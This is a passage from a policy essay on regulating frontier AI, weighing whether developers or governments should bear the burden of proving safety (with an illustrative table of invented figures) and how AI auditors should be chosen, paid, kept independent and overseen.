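In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 developers have unsafe systems. A regulator with the power of approval could allow the release of only the systems that pass the check. A court could not block a system merely for failing the check, because 73 per cent of the systems that fail are safe. If the government could prove danger for 20 of the unsafe systems and never won a case against a safe one, courts would block only those 20, and the other 80 unsafe systems could be released.

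| Who bears the burden | Safe systems released | Safe systems held back | Unsafe systems released | Unsafe systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 630 | 270 | 1 | 99 |
| The government | 900 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

With these invented figures, putting the burden on the developer prevents 79 unsafe releases and holds back 270 safe systems. It is the better rule if an unsafe release does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe system. For an agent that might delete one customer's records, either rule could be better. For a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, the harm is so much greater that the developer should bear the burden, even if the check is much worse than this one.

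Another reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the evidence, and a government that must first show imminent danger may not know which trials to ask about. A danger can also be serious without being imminent. In May, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim about automated research. If the burden had been on Anthropic, that finding would have been a reason to refuse approval until it supplied better evidence. Under the leaked draft's test, the finding would have had no effect, because METR also thought the risk was low.

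The first argument for putting the burden of proof on the government is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for the most advanced models. A regulator that required one would have to either reject all of these models, including those that find security flaws or help with medical research, or approve safety cases it knew were inadequate. Requiring approval also gives officials great power over a few companies, which they could use to favour some or punish critics. Requiring the government to show a judge evidence of danger would limit that power. Meanwhile, developers in countries that don't require approval would keep releasing models.

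These are good arguments against a badly designed approval system but weaker ones against requiring approval at all. A regulator can accept a narrower claim, allow a limited release or require safeguards around the model, as verifiers in other industries do. It can also give reasons for its decision, which the developer may challenge in court. The objection about the state of the science is harder to answer for the most dangerous models, but if nobody can show that such a model is safe, that is at least as good a reason to delay its release as to allow it.

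Delay is a more practical problem. A legislature can limit it with a deadline, but then the law must state what happens when the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, would evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry out the evaluations. If five companies each released a model every two months and CAISI could finish two evaluations a month, one model in five would be released without a completed evaluation. A deadline that lets the developer go ahead by default puts the burden back on the government, whatever the rest of the law provides.

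The direct cost of an audit is a minor objection for the largest companies, because even several million dollars a year is little to a company that spends billions on computing. That amount could be too much for a small developer, which is a reason to make the duties depend on the developer's size or, better, on what its model can do.

Trade secrets are a stronger objection, because a leak could give a competitor years of work or help a hostile state steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries already use. Auditors can work in the company's offices on monitored computers, and only a few members of the team need to see the most sensitive files. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it, particularly if one auditor works for several competitors. Putting the burden on the government does not avoid the problem, since the government would need much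 of the same evidence to persuade a court.

The burden of proof can also shift to the developer after failures. California let Waymo's cars use freeways until they repeatedly entered closed sections, then barred them until the company could show that it had fixed the fault. This approach works when early failures are small enough to learn from, but it doesn't protect against a model whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

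### Who pays, chooses and checks the auditor

All these rules depend on auditors who will report bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from formal qualifications, but the accord does leave this gap. An auditor could help design a company's controls, agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks, and then issue a favourable report.

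In most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result helps only a little, because the auditor will still want next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Other professions treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. That limit is hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that served only the five leading companies would get 20 per cent of its fees from each if they all paid the same.

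Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or the whole industry could pay into a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues think the evidence is too limited to recommend one funding model, but an experiment in Gujarat, India, is encouraging. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

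The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. A smoke measurement is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a safety case. But a regulator could adopt random assignment and a central fund for AI audits without solving any technical problem.

Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for fees. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. However, governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, and a government that wants its national companies to win a race has a reason to be lenient.

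METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it needs them to grant it access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving them access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and argues that only a law could make every company accept them.

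Auditors who work closely with a company's staff risk losing their independence. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo expects auditors to find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Some of the conflict between access and independence can be avoided if one team works inside the company and another, which has never met the staff, repeats part of the first team's work from the same records.

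Someone must also check the auditors. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish bad practice. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and publish how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement may be low at first, since the two careful readers of the air-traffic safety case found mostly different faults. Several governments could appoint the body's board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or industry to capture.

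Such a body would also have to decide when an auditor is liable for a mistake. If AI companies could sue auditors over honest but damaging reports, auditors might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems, but they would have less reason to be careful if nobody could sue them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection only for auditors who follow established good practice, and only if someone remains liable for the harm.

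For now, qualified people are scarce. In January 2026, the specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. Some states have started to establish AI auditing as a profession. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for AI auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a public register and allows only those on it to audit AI systems. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027, after the accord's signatories are due to have hired their auditors.
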